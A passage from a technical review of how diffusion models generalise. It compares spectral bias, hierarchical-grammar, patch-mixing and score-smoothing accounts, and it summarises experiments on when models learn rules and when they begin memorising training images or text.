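This is weaker support than it looks, because a classifier computes its deep features from its early ones. If a model produced correct layouts with blurred surfaces, the early features would be wrong, and the deep features probably would be too. The deep features would then be unlikely to match real images first, even if the model had learned layout before texture.

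### The case for coarse structure first

A separate line of theory predicts that diffusion models learn coarse structure before fine detail. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) solved the equations that describe how a linear denoiser trains. A linear denoiser can only multiply its input by a matrix and add a constant, so it uses only the data's mean and the covariances between pairs of pixels.

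The covariances define a set of independent patterns, called principal components, and the denoiser learns each one separately. For a pattern with variance λ and mean zero, it learns a single weight w, and its average squared error is

(1 − w)² λ + w² σ²

The denoiser's error on a pattern has two sources, shrinking the pattern and letting noise through. The weight that minimizes the total error is λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is the pattern's variance and σ² is the noise variance. Gradient descent with step size η approaches this weight exponentially, at a rate of 2η(λ + σ²). At σ² = 0.1, a pattern with variance 100 converges about 90 times as fast as one with variance 1. Wang and Pehlevan found that the training time needed for generated images to have the right amount of a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/λ.

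In photographs, the high-variance patterns are coarse. In faces, they describe the overall shape, while the low-variance patterns describe fine texture. A linear denoiser therefore learns a blurred face first and sharpens it as training continues. This order, known as *spectral bias*, does not come from a shortage of data. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) classifies the analysis as a population-limit one, in which data is unlimited and only the speed of training matters.

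Spectral bias and the grammar predict opposite defects in a model whose training is stopped early. Based on spectral bias, Wang and Pehlevan expect a correct outline with poor details, such as letter strokes and finger joints. The grammar predicts well-formed fingers but too many of them on a hand.

Favero treats the two orders as opposites and counts the results on text and ImageNet as evidence against any account based on pair correlations alone. But the order also depends on the network's architecture. Wang and Pehlevan confirmed their law in U-Nets built from fully connected layers, which have no built-in preference for nearby pixels. In ordinary convolutional U-Nets, many patterns appeared at almost the same time, and learning started with small patches. In their theory, the difference comes from the small filters, because restricting a filter to nearby pixels changes what the network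 learns first, while reusing the same weights at every position only speeds learning up.

The U-Net that Favero and colleagues trained on ImageNet also has small convolutional filters, so it might have learned textures first even on data with no parts. The same doubt applies to their RHM experiments, in which the filters matched the branches of the tree. The OpenWebText model is a transformer and has no such filters, so it is the better test in this respect, although faster detection of strong correlations could instead explain its results.

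The two accounts also differ in that spectral bias concerns the variance of pixel patterns, while the grammar concerns parts, and an eye is a part at any size. Sclocchi and colleagues call the two descriptions complementary, with the spectrum describing the geometry of an image and the hierarchy its meaning. A model could learn the blurred layout of a photograph early and still learn what an eye looks like before it learns how eyes, nose and mouth make a face. Spectral bias would contradict the grammar only if models learned how parts are arranged before they learned the parts, and the linear theory cannot describe parts.

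Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, found another order, in which a network learned relations between pairs of pixels before relations among three or more. They trained a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and, during training, tested it on artificial images drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariances. For about the first thousand steps, the network denoised the real images no better than the artificial ones, so it was using only pairwise relations. After that it did better on the real images, so it had begun to use relations among more pixels. The same happened with photographs of faces.

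They also proved, for a much simpler network and artificial data, that learning relations between pairs of variables takes a number of samples proportional to the dimension d, while learning relations among four variables takes at least on the order of d³. For an image of 1,024 pixels, d³ is about a billion. But if the hidden causes of the two kinds of relation are correlated, the four-variable relations also take only on the order of d samples. Structure that links simple and complex statistics can therefore greatly reduce the number of samples needed to learn the complex ones, even without a tree.

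This progression from simple to complex statistics is neither local-first nor global-first, since pair relations can span any distance. A network that has learned only pair relations generates cloudy, texture-like images, so the textures in ImageNet samples from the start of training may mean that the model has learned covariances but not yet any parts.

### What would separate a grammar from other structure

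Favero considers the combination of local-first learning and a susceptibility peak strong evidence for hierarchical composition. It rules out the simplest alternatives. A Gaussian random field has no peak at intermediate noise, and in the control experiment the two-cluster mixture lost its details before its class.

But these controls tested one alternative at a time. Suppose a dataset had many classes, and the images of each class also had a power-law spectrum. The class could change suddenly, patches of colour could outlast it, and the susceptibility could peak when the class changes, all without any rules for combining parts. Running such data through the same classifiers would show how much of the ImageNet result depends on composition. The artificial images of Bardone and colleagues could provide a similar control for the order of learning. If a convolutional U-Net trained on them also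 matched the early ResNet layers first, that order would be weak evidence that networks learn small parts before large ones.

A grammar's most specific prediction is that neighbouring tokens are more likely to change together if they are close in the tree. In the 16-token RHM strings of the running example, tokens 7 and 8 share a parent, while tokens 8 and 9 share only the root, so tokens 7 and 8 should change together far more often. A random field treats all neighbouring pairs alike. In "the old man took the book", a grammar predicts that "old" and "man" are more likely to change together than "man" and "took". Sclocchi and colleagues averaged over all pairs at the same distance, which hides this difference by mixing pairs inside a phrase with pairs that straddle a boundary. They suggest interpreting the blocks in terms of grammatical structure in future work. If the edges of the blocks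 in WikiText matched the phrase boundaries that linguists mark, neither distance nor a change of topic could easily explain the match.

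## Whether models learn the rules before they memorise the examples

The fourth premise is that, during training, a model starts to produce valid new combinations before it produces copies of training examples. Testing this requires a way to recognise a copy.

### Measuring memorisation

For strings, the Hamming distance is enough. Generated images rarely match a training image exactly, so the usual test compares two distances. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances, pixel by pixel, from a generated image to its nearest and second-nearest training images. The image counts as memorised if

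d₁/d₂ < 1/3

*Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) points out that the percentage of images that meet this criterion doesn't show how many different training images the model copies. The test also fails when a picture occurs twice in the training set, because a near-copy is equally close to both, so the ratio is near 1 and the copy counts as new. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) instead compares the distance to the nearest training image with the distance to the nearest image in a held-out set. This works with duplicates, but it has to correct for the sizes of the two sets, because the nearest neighbour in a larger set tends to be closer.

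Both tests need the full training set. An extraction attack instead tries to make the finished model reproduce training images. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, attacked Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on 160 million images. They generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images. Different starting noise normally gives different images, so they suspected a copy whenever at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. They extracted over a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and another model, Imagen.

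This proves that large models copy, but it doesn't show how often, because the search concentrated on duplicated images. The criterion for a copy was also narrow, and a recognisable new photograph of Barack Obama did not count because it was far from every training image in pixel distance. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a kind of copy he called a "template verbatim", in which the model reproduces a training image largely intact. The match becomes clear only after masking the parts that differ.

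### Two times in training

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when during training a model begins to produce good samples and when it begins to copy its training images. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale face photographs from the CelebA dataset, each 32×32 pixels. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features an image classifier extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

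In a network with four million parameters, FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of training images n. Copies of training images appeared after about 300n steps, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and three million for 10,000. The period in which the model generates good new faces therefore grows with the training set. If the same pattern held for smaller training sets, the two times would coincide at about 330 images.

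Repetition does not explain why copying begins later with larger training sets. It was a possible explanation because each step used up to 512 images, so after 300n steps the network had trained on every image about 150,000 times, regardless of n. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the whole training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had trained on each of its images equally often. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to n.

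Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, offer an explanation based on how the score changes near a training image. At low noise, the memorising denoiser pulls every nearby point towards that image. To copy the training set, a network has to learn a separate pull for each of its P images. They analysed kernel regression, a simplified model of network training in which each component of the target has its own learning rate λ and the remaining error shrinks as exp(−λτ) with training time τ. The smooth part of the score, which depends on the data source and not on the particular sample, has rates that don't change with P. The pull towards one image matters for only a fraction 1/P of the training data, so it is learned at a rate of order σ^ν/P, where σ is the noise level and ν depends on the kernel. This gives

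copying time ≳ P/σ^ν

The proof covers kernel methods, not U-Nets, although simulations of small networks followed the same law even when they developed new internal features.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart also trained much larger networks, U-Nets with about 500 million parameters, on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. By the end, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for small ones. They then used *early stopping*, which ends training when the error on separate validation images begins to diverge from the error on the training images. With 16,384 images, the early-stopped model had an FID of 5.4, and none of its outputs met the criterion for a copy. The FID was measured against all of CIFAR-10, which is several times larger than the training set. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*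 (2026) warns that FID can reward copying if the reference images are the training images. A fit to runs with at most 2,048 images predicted, to within 12%, when copying would begin with 16,384 images.

The same law held for text. A masked diffusion model with 165 million parameters, trained on 64 to 1,024 passages of 256 characters from Wikipedia, first improved on unseen text and then began to copy its training text. Its copies contained small errors, such as "af autonomous workers groups" for "of autonomous workers groups".

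In these experiments, models generate good new samples before they start copying training examples. The experiments don't establish whether the models have learned composition rules by that point or something much simpler, since the smooth part of the score could reflect either.

### The race in a grammar

Researchers can check directly whether RHM strings obey the rules. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart used a three-level grammar with v = 16, m = 4 and s = 2. For this grammar, the formula v · m^(L+1) predicts that a model needs 4,096 training strings to learn all the rules. Networks trained on fewer strings produced valid output only when they copied training strings. When networks were trained on 4,096 or 16,384 strings, more than 85% of their output obeyed every rule before they began copying. The early-stopped model trained on 16,384 strings also used all the rules about equally often and combined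 them independently, as the grammar does.

The network learns the rules in a time proportional to the number of strings the grammar requires, and it starts copying training strings after a time proportional to the size of the training set. If the training set is much larger than the grammar requires, the network therefore learns the rules before it starts copying. The fourth premise then largely follows from the third, that a feasible number of samples is enough to learn the rules.

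A model with too few training examples to learn all the rules can still learn those at some levels before it starts memorising. The researchers trained a network on 1,024 strings from a five-level grammar with v = 16 and m = 3, which requires about 12,000. The network learned the lower-level rules but never those of the top two levels. Its strings obeyed the top-level rules only once it had begun to copy training examples, because a copied string is valid at every level. An improvement in overall coherence late in training can therefore be a sign of memorisation.

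Two networks, each trained on its own 1,024 strings from this grammar, made nearly the same predictions until they began copying their training strings, although neither had learned the complete grammar. So when separate models generate the same images, the agreement may reflect only the small-scale rules.

### Typical examples go first

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* examines which training examples a model copies first, whereas so far we have treated copying as starting for the whole training set at once. A model could plausibly copy outliers first, because it still makes its largest errors on them after learning the general pattern. It could also plausibly start with examples made of common parts, because it has been trained on those parts more often.

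The researchers trained networks on 20,000 different strings from the running example, with unequal rule probabilities at one level. At each stage of training, they generated 100,000 strings and recorded which training strings appeared for the first time. Chance can explain few of these matches. If all 6.44 billion valid strings were equally likely, a perfect model would generate a training string about once in every three batches of this size.

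Strings made with common rules appeared first, and the average delay grew roughly in line with the negative logarithm of a string's probability. No string occurred twice, so removing duplicates could not have prevented this.

A string that occurs only once in the training set can still share parts with other strings. Suppose the unequal probabilities apply just below the root, where each rule governs half a string, and the four rules for each symbol have probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Each rule allows 4⁶ = 4,096 different halves. If the symbols are equally common, a particular half made with the most common rule occurs about 0.8 times on average among the 20,000 training strings, and one made with the rarest rule about 0.2 times. The common half is therefore four times as likely to appear in another string. The kernel argument suggests that the network should fit a piece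 that occurs several times sooner than one that occurs once, because the repeated piece carries more weight in the training loss.

To detect copied pieces, the paper has to allow for matches that a fair model would produce. In this example, the training set contains about 54% of the possible halves for a symbol's most common rule, so 54% of a fair model's halves would match. Let f be this fraction and c the fraction of generated halves that match. The paper's measure of *partial memorisation* is

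λ = (c − f)/(1 − f)

which is 0 for fair sampling and 1 if every half is a copy. With f = 0.54 and c = 0.77, λ is 0.5. In the trained networks, λ rose for eight-token halves before any complete copies were detectable, and it rose fastest for the common rules.

A model in this state can join two memorised halves into a string that is absent from the training set. The string is new and obeys the top-level rule, but the model has copied everything below that level. Copying therefore has to be tested at each level of the tree, because a test on whole samples covers only the top. The paper also found that networks overproduced the common pieces as memorisation set in, an effect it calls "slop". The error on unseen strings generally rose before this happened, so early stopping can avoid it, though the gap between the two is small.

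The researchers found the same order in a model trained on 10,000 CelebA faces. They used 40 labelled attributes, such as "bald", to estimate how typical each face was, and the model copied typical faces first.

Merger and Goldt (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the models copied isolated images most and generated new images mainly where training images were close together. Their theory treats the model as a sum of small bumps centred on the training images. If a region of radius h around a point contains a fraction p of the data distribution, about pP of the P training images fall in it. In high dimensions, the model mostly copies when pP is far below 1 and mostly blends neighbouring images when pP is far above 1.

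The two results are compatible because the studies measure rarity differently. Merger and Goldt measure an image's pixel distance from other images, while the other experiments measure how common its parts or attributes are. A photograph of a smiling face with brown hair has common attributes but can still be far from every other photograph in pixel distance. The studies also differ in whether they examine which examples a model copies first or which it copies most often. Nobody has yet varied both kinds of rarity in one experiment.

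### Outputs that depend on no single example

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) tested whether an output would have been different without particular training images, rather than looking for similar ones. They left out one training image, or all the images of one person or artist, and generated again from the same starting noise. They call the largest change that any such omission causes the *counterfactual radius*.

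Training a new model to leave out each image would take too much computation, so they averaged the outputs of several networks trained on overlapping parts of the data. With four networks, for example, each of six images can go to a different pair. Dropping networks 1 and 2 then removes only the image given to that pair, because every other image went to at least one of the remaining networks. The scheme scales well because twenty networks provide 184,756 different groups of ten.

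Across 24 such ensembles, trained on 256 to 162,770 images from seven datasets, the average radius fell as the training set grew. The same happened when the omitted part was a fixed share of the data, and when Dai and Gifford retrained ordinary models from scratch on 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits. With digits in pure black and white, 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed identical in every pixel, whichever training image was left out.

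In the larger models, a training image's similarity to a generated picture was a poor guide to how much it had influenced that picture. For one picture from a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the most similar training image was a landscape by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work from the training data left the picture largely unchanged.

Dai and Gifford conjecture that the features a model relies on recur throughout the training set, so no single example is essential. Reusable parts would have this effect, but so would any statistic computed from many images. Removing one of 100,000 training images would barely change a model that learned only the average image and the covariances between pixels, even though such a model would represent no parts or rules.

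Failing to trace an output to a training example doesn't rule out copying. If the same photograph occurs twice in the training data, a model may reproduce it from either copy, so leaving one out changes little. Dai and Gifford therefore suggest that removing duplicates, which reduces copying, may make outputs easier to attribute. Their result is good evidence that most outputs of a model trained on plenty of data do not depend on one source. To provide evidence for composition, an experiment would have to remove every example of a part or combination and see what the model can still generate.

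### What decides the race

The size of the training set matters most, but the number of images needed to avoid copying depends on the network. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, trained models with 6.7 to 83 million parameters on up to 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The training set size at which models stopped copying grew roughly in proportion to the width of the network. Bonnaire and colleagues had found that doubling the width halves both the time a model takes to produce good samples and the time it takes to start copying. If all models train for the same number of steps, a network twice as wide therefore needs twice as many images to avoid copying. If each model instead stops training at the right moment, width makes little difference, at least between one and 16 million parameters.

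Pai and colleagues also found that when training sets were just larger than the size at which copying stops, the images were new but blurred, and FID temporarily got worse. A model can therefore stop copying without learning to generate well.

Early stopping can fail to prevent a model from memorising images that are duplicated in its training set. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that extraction succeeds more often for images with more duplicates and that removing duplicates reduces memorisation. A heavily repeated photograph behaves like part of a much smaller training set, so a model may copy it long before it copies other images. Removing duplicates does not eliminate memorisation, since Webster extracted template verbatims from models trained on de-duplicated data, and parts common to many images remain.

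In the RHM, the fourth premise holds for every level whose rules the model can learn from a training set of the given size, provided training stops before the model memorises the examples. For photographs and text, the experiments show that models produce good new samples before widespread copying begins. It is still unknown whether models also learn the rules for large parts before then, because nobody knows how many examples those rules require.

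## Rival explanations: local patches and smoothed scores

Besides composition rules, two simpler mechanisms could explain how real models generate new samples, and neither requires the network to represent parts such as eyes or wheels. The network might process each small region of an image separately and so mix pieces of different training images, or it might learn a smoothed version of the exact score and so generate images that lie between training images.

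### The best denoiser that sees only a patch

Kamb and Ganguli started from two properties of convolutional networks. One is locality, since small filters limit how far an input pixel's influence reaches in the output. The other is *translation equivariance*, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same filters everywhere. They then worked out which denoiser with both properties has the lowest training loss.

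Such a denoiser is a single function that takes a noisy patch of P × P pixels and estimates the clean value of the pixel at its centre. It gives the same answer for the same patch wherever the patch occurs. The derivation is therefore the same as for the memorising denoiser, with patches in place of whole images, and the estimate for pixel q is

D_q(x; σ) = Σ w_p c_p / Σ w_p, where w_p = exp(−‖x_q − p‖² / 2σ²)

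Here x_q is the noisy patch centred on q, p runs over every patch in every training image, and c_p is the colour of the pixel at the centre of p. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 contain about 51 million patches, one for each pixel.

The memorising denoiser has one set of weights for the whole image, but this denoiser has a separate set for each pixel, so distant pixels can follow different training images. Equivariance alone would only let the model generate shifted copies of training images. Locality lets it mix patches from different images, but without equivariance each patch would have to stay where it was in its training image.

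Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. A smaller version is easy to calculate by hand. Let black be −1 and white +1, and let each image be a ring of six pixels with a window of three. The same algebra as in the earlier two-point example gives

D_q = tanh((x_(q−1) + x_q + x_(q+1)) / σ²)

For the memorising denoiser, the sum runs over all six pixels. At σ = 0.5, a noisy ring might give:

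| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy value | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Sum over the window | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Local estimate | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Memorising estimate | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

The memorising denoiser turns the whole ring black. The local denoiser produces three white pixels and three black ones, an image not in the training set.

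Kamb and Ganguli proved that if sampling with the local denoiser converges, every pixel equals the centre of the training patch most similar to the patch around that pixel. In this example, each pixel must therefore have the majority colour of its window. Twenty of the 64 possible patterns meet this condition, and a ring of 32 pixels has about 4.9 million such patterns. The number of new images grows exponentially with the number of pixels, although the training set still contains only two images.

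### How well patches predict trained networks

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a U-Net and a simpler design called a ResNet. They gave each network and the formula the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. The measure was r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. The table gives medians over 100 images, with the prediction of the memorising denoiser for comparison:

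| Dataset | ResNet: patches | ResNet: memorising | U-Net: patches | U-Net: memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

This is impressive for a formula with no trained weights, but the formula still depends on the trained network for its window size. The window has to shrink as the noise falls, down to 3 × 3 pixels at the end. Kamb and Ganguli had no way to predict the size in advance, so they chose it at each noise level by comparing the formula with the network.

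The edges of the image also give the networks information about a pixel's position. Convolutional networks usually fill the area outside the image with zeros, so the formula compares a patch near an edge only with training patches at the same distance from that edge. When Kamb and Ganguli removed this cue by joining opposite edges, networks trained on MNIST produced images that looked more like textures than digits. For the U-Net trained on faces, the formula fit best when every patch kept its original position, probably because eyes and mouths occur in much the same places in every photograph.

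The networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula often produced the same error from the same noise. Late in sampling, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so a region can become a trouser leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere. A model that has learned only the lower levels of a grammar makes similar mistakes, such as a six-fingered hand, so these errors don't favour either explanation. With more data, a network that was still learning the grammar's higher-level rules should make fewer such errors, while one with fixed small windows should keep making them.

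Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which are not local. For a U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the formula's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the memorising denoiser. In the largest group of images, the network's output looked like the formula's patchwork with a coherent object carved out of it, often against a smoother background. The formula does not explain how the network produces that object.

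A high r² can also hide this kind of failure, because it depends mostly on matching large areas of light and colour. A blurred picture of a dog can score well against a sharp one. A high r² therefore shows that patches predict much of the image, but not that they predict its parts.

### Where locality comes from

The training loss penalises a denoiser very little for relying on local patches. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a similar patch-based account at about the same time in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*. They found that, for noisy versions of training images, fairly small patches give the same estimate as the exact denoiser at most noise levels. A patch often contains enough detail to identify the training image it came from, so the rest of the image adds nothing. The local and exact denoisers differ mainly on images unlike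 the training examples, which the sampler encounters but the training loss doesn't cover.

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the convolutional design. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attributes it instead to the statistics of the training images. The paper compares trained networks with the *Wiener filter*, the solution that Wang and Pehlevan's linear denoiser reaches at the end of training. In this filter, the noise level and the covariances in the data determine how much each input pixel contributes to each output pixel.

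An example with two pixels shows how this produces locality. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, as neighbours in a photograph might have. At σ = 1, the filter estimates the first pixel as 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. At σ = 0.1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04, so the neighbour hardly matters. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero at every noise level. In diverse photographs, correlation fades with distance, so the filter relies mainly on nearby pixels, and on a smaller area as the noise falls.

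On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a transformer had similar regions of sensitivity, both close to the Wiener filter's, although attention gives the transformer access to the whole image. On centred photographs of faces, the regions were not local, and the estimate for a pixel near one eye also depended on pixels near the other.

Lukoianov and colleagues then added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in the same place but in a random colour, so that the pixels of the W varied together. A U-Net trained on these images became sensitive to a W-shaped region at low noise levels. Since the architecture was unchanged, this is good evidence that the data can determine which pixels a network uses.

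They also replaced the square windows in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with regions calculated from the covariance, which removes the need to measure the network. On CIFAR-10, this version reached an average r² of 0.59 against a trained U-Net, compared with 0.30 for the square windows and 0.41 for the Wiener filter alone. Two copies of the U-Net trained from different starting weights matched each other at 0.85, so even the best formula leaves much unexplained.

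The 0.30 is far below the 0.90 or more that Kamb and Ganguli reported on the same dataset. The two groups used different networks and sampling settings. Kamb and Ganguli also left out normalisation layers, which can carry information across the whole image, so their high figures may apply only to unusually local networks.

Neither result settles whether the architecture matters. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and sampled from the same starting noise:

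| Change to the U-Net | Generated images |
|---|---|
| None (three pooling layers, which reduce resolution) | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Opposite edges joined | Features without fixed positions |

The data were identical, so data statistics alone cannot explain the differences. Window size can't fully explain them either, because the unchanged network and the last two variants have the same maximum window. Levine and Weiss conclude that a model works well only when its architecture's biases match the data. One weakness is that 1,000 images is close to the dataset size at which models start copying soon after they produce good samples, so some variants might differ mainly in how quickly they reach each stage.

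Their theorems show exactly how the generated distribution depends on architecture for simple denoisers. A linear denoiser always generates a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data. A polynomial denoiser of degree d uses only the data's moments up to order 2d, which are averages of products of at most 2d pixel values. The first theorem also implies that a good r² proves little. The Wiener filter, which is linear, came second in nearly all the comparisons by Lukoianov and colleagues, yet it can only generate Gaussian images, which have no parts.

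These findings are compatible if the data determine which pixels are useful and the architecture determines whether a network can use them without storing whole images. Lukoianov and colleagues take a position close to this in the revised version of their paper. They accept that architecture affects quality but still argue that its main role is to capture locality already present in the data.

Their analysis also assumes that a network's regions of sensitivity are the same for every input image. An earlier paper, *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues, 2023), avoids this assumption. It proposes that a network denoises an image by reducing it to a few wave-like patterns adapted to the image's structure. Such a denoiser can use different patterns for a face and a tree, while the Wiener filter uses one fixed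 set for the whole dataset. This explains why networks generalise better than a linear filter, but patterns that follow the edges in an image don't specify which objects go together.

### Smoothing the score

The second mechanism doesn't depend on patches. In the earlier example with training points at −1 and +1, the exact denoiser at low noise is almost a step function. Chen found that small networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, learn a gentler slope. In the notation used here, the smoothed denoiser is

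D(x; σ) = x/(1 − κσ) if |x| < 1 − κσ, and otherwise the nearer training point

where κ sets how narrow the sloping part is. A smaller κ means more smoothing.

In the earlier table, one sample had reached x = 0.24 at σ = 0.25. The exact denoiser's estimate was 0.999, and the sample went on to +1. With κ = 2, the smoothed estimate is 0.24/0.5 = 0.48. As σ falls, the sample and the slope change in a way that keeps the estimate at 0.48, so the sample ends there.

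Smoothing here adds little to the network's training error because the network rarely trains on inputs between the points. At σ = 0.1, a noisy training example lands within 0.5 of zero about once in 3.5 million draws. Chen proved that, at low noise, the smoothed function bends less than twice as much as the minimum possible for its level of training error. For simple networks, weight decay is essentially a penalty on bending, so it favours functions like this one.

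Still, smoothing of this strength produces few new samples in the two-point example. If the sampler switches to the smoothed denoiser at σ = 0.25, about 98% of samples end exactly on a training point. With κ = 0.5, the share of new samples rises from 2% to 31%, but the training error is larger than Chen's proof allows.

The more important result is for higher dimensions. Suppose the training points lie along a line. Perpendicular to the line, the exact score is already linear, so smoothing doesn't change it and it still pulls samples onto the line. Along the line, smoothing weakens the pull towards individual points, so samples can stop between them. Stopping the sampler early with the exact score would instead only give training points with noise in every direction.

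*Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026), a Google Research post, applies the same explanation to photographs. Realistic images occupy a thin surface, or *manifold*, within the space of all possible pixel values, and smoothing lets a model fill the gaps between training images without leaving that surface. Chen's experiments support this for simple shapes, including curved two-dimensional surfaces in spaces of up to 20 dimensions. Smoothing also occurred without weight decay, probably because gradient descent itself tends to produce smooth functions.

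Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, describe the same effect in terms of the weights in the memorising denoiser. In high dimensions, at low noise, moving the sample slightly can shift nearly all the weight from one training image to another. They argue that a network can't follow such abrupt changes, so several nearby images influence its estimate. They also smooth the weights themselves, by dividing the exponent in each weight by a temperature. At x = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 in the two-point example, a temperature of 5 reduces the weight of the nearer point from over 99% to 73%. They report that this smoothing reduces memorisation while keeping image quality high, but too high a temperature brings in distant training images and takes the sample off the manifold.

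Smoothing works when the training images are close enough together for the space between them to contain valid images. When Chen trained networks on points spaced evenly around a circle, the generated samples lay on nearly straight lines between neighbours, forming a polygon. With eight points on a circle of radius 1, the middle of each side is 7.6% too close to the centre, and with 32 points the error is 0.5%. The number of points needed to keep them this close grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface. Two photographs of different faces are usually so far apart that the images on a straight line between them look like double exposures. A model could avoid this by interpolating in better coordinates, such as the position of each eye, but then the explanation depends on how it learned those coordinates.

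### What the accounts predict

The accounts overlap on new samples of simple data, so tests need cases where their predictions differ:

| | Patch mixing | Score smoothing | Composition rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global coherence | Fails beyond the window, except where position or borders help | Good if nearby training images blend well, otherwise double exposures | Good up to the highest level learned |
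| More training data | More patches to choose from, but coherence improves only if the window grows | Smaller gaps and more accurate blends | Higher levels of rules become learnable in turn |
| Change of architecture | A larger window means more coherence but also more copying | Matters mainly through how smooth the learned function is | Changes how much data the rules take, but not the rules themselves |
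| Held-out combinations | Possible if every local patch occurs in training | Not by interpolation alone | Possible if the learned rule is general enough |

The explanations differ most in their predictions for held-out combinations. In the earlier example, the training images include red circles, red squares and blue circles but no blue square. They contain blue interiors and blue edges but no blue corners, so a patch model should fail at the corners unless its windows are too small to distinguish a corner from a curve. For smoothing, we can give each image two coordinates, the first 0 for red or 1 for blue, and the second 0 for circle or 1 for square. The training images are at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the blue square at (1, 1) lies outside the triangle they form, so blending them can't produce it, although a model that had learned to set colour and shape independently could.

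The table gives predictions for the pure form of each account. A real network could combine the accounts, for example by smoothing the weights of patches, or by applying composition rules to large objects and patch mixing to textures. The results on architecture rule out any version in which window size or data statistics alone determine what a model generates.

### A rival, or the lowest level of a grammar?

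Patch mixing is roughly what a denoiser would do if it had learned only the lowest rules of a grammar. In the earlier small-grammar example, "c a b ▢", a denoiser given only the last pair could not rule out c as the missing token. If a model chose every pair separately, all its pairs would be valid, but a third of its strings would break a higher rule. In the running example, where strings have 16 tokens, 94% of the strings would break a higher rule.

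Larger windows would correct some of these mistakes, but a patch model has to store the contents of each window. In the running example, 72 rules generate all 98,304 valid blocks of eight tokens. A model with the rules can produce a valid block that was not in its training data, whereas a patch model with an eight-token window tends to reproduce stored ones. Given enough training strings, the networks of Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart generated mostly valid strings before they began copying, which neither small patches nor blends of similar strings can easily explain. Networks can therefore do more than mix patches when the data require it. Photographs may require it less, because nearby pixels are so easy to predict from each other.

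*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates the stage of denoising at which local information stops being sufficient for photographs to the stage at which an image settles into a category. An animal with stripes on its head probably has stripes on its hindquarters too, because both depend on whether it is a zebra. The paper assumes that the category explains at least a fixed fraction of the dependence between distant regions that the pixels in between don't explain. Under this assumption, it proves that a local denoiser can make large errors only at noise levels where the category is partly uncertain. The denoiser avoids them at low noise because each neighbourhood identifies the category by itself, and at high noise because even the whole image contains almost no information about the category.

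Experiments on large models agree with this. In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) restricted attention between image regions to a local window in two transformers, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3. In both models, the restriction changed the estimated score most around the noise levels where the category was being decided. Liu and colleagues found that giving Stable Diffusion 3 a text description of the scene reduced the gap between local and global estimates by 21% to 24%, with longer descriptions reducing it slightly more.

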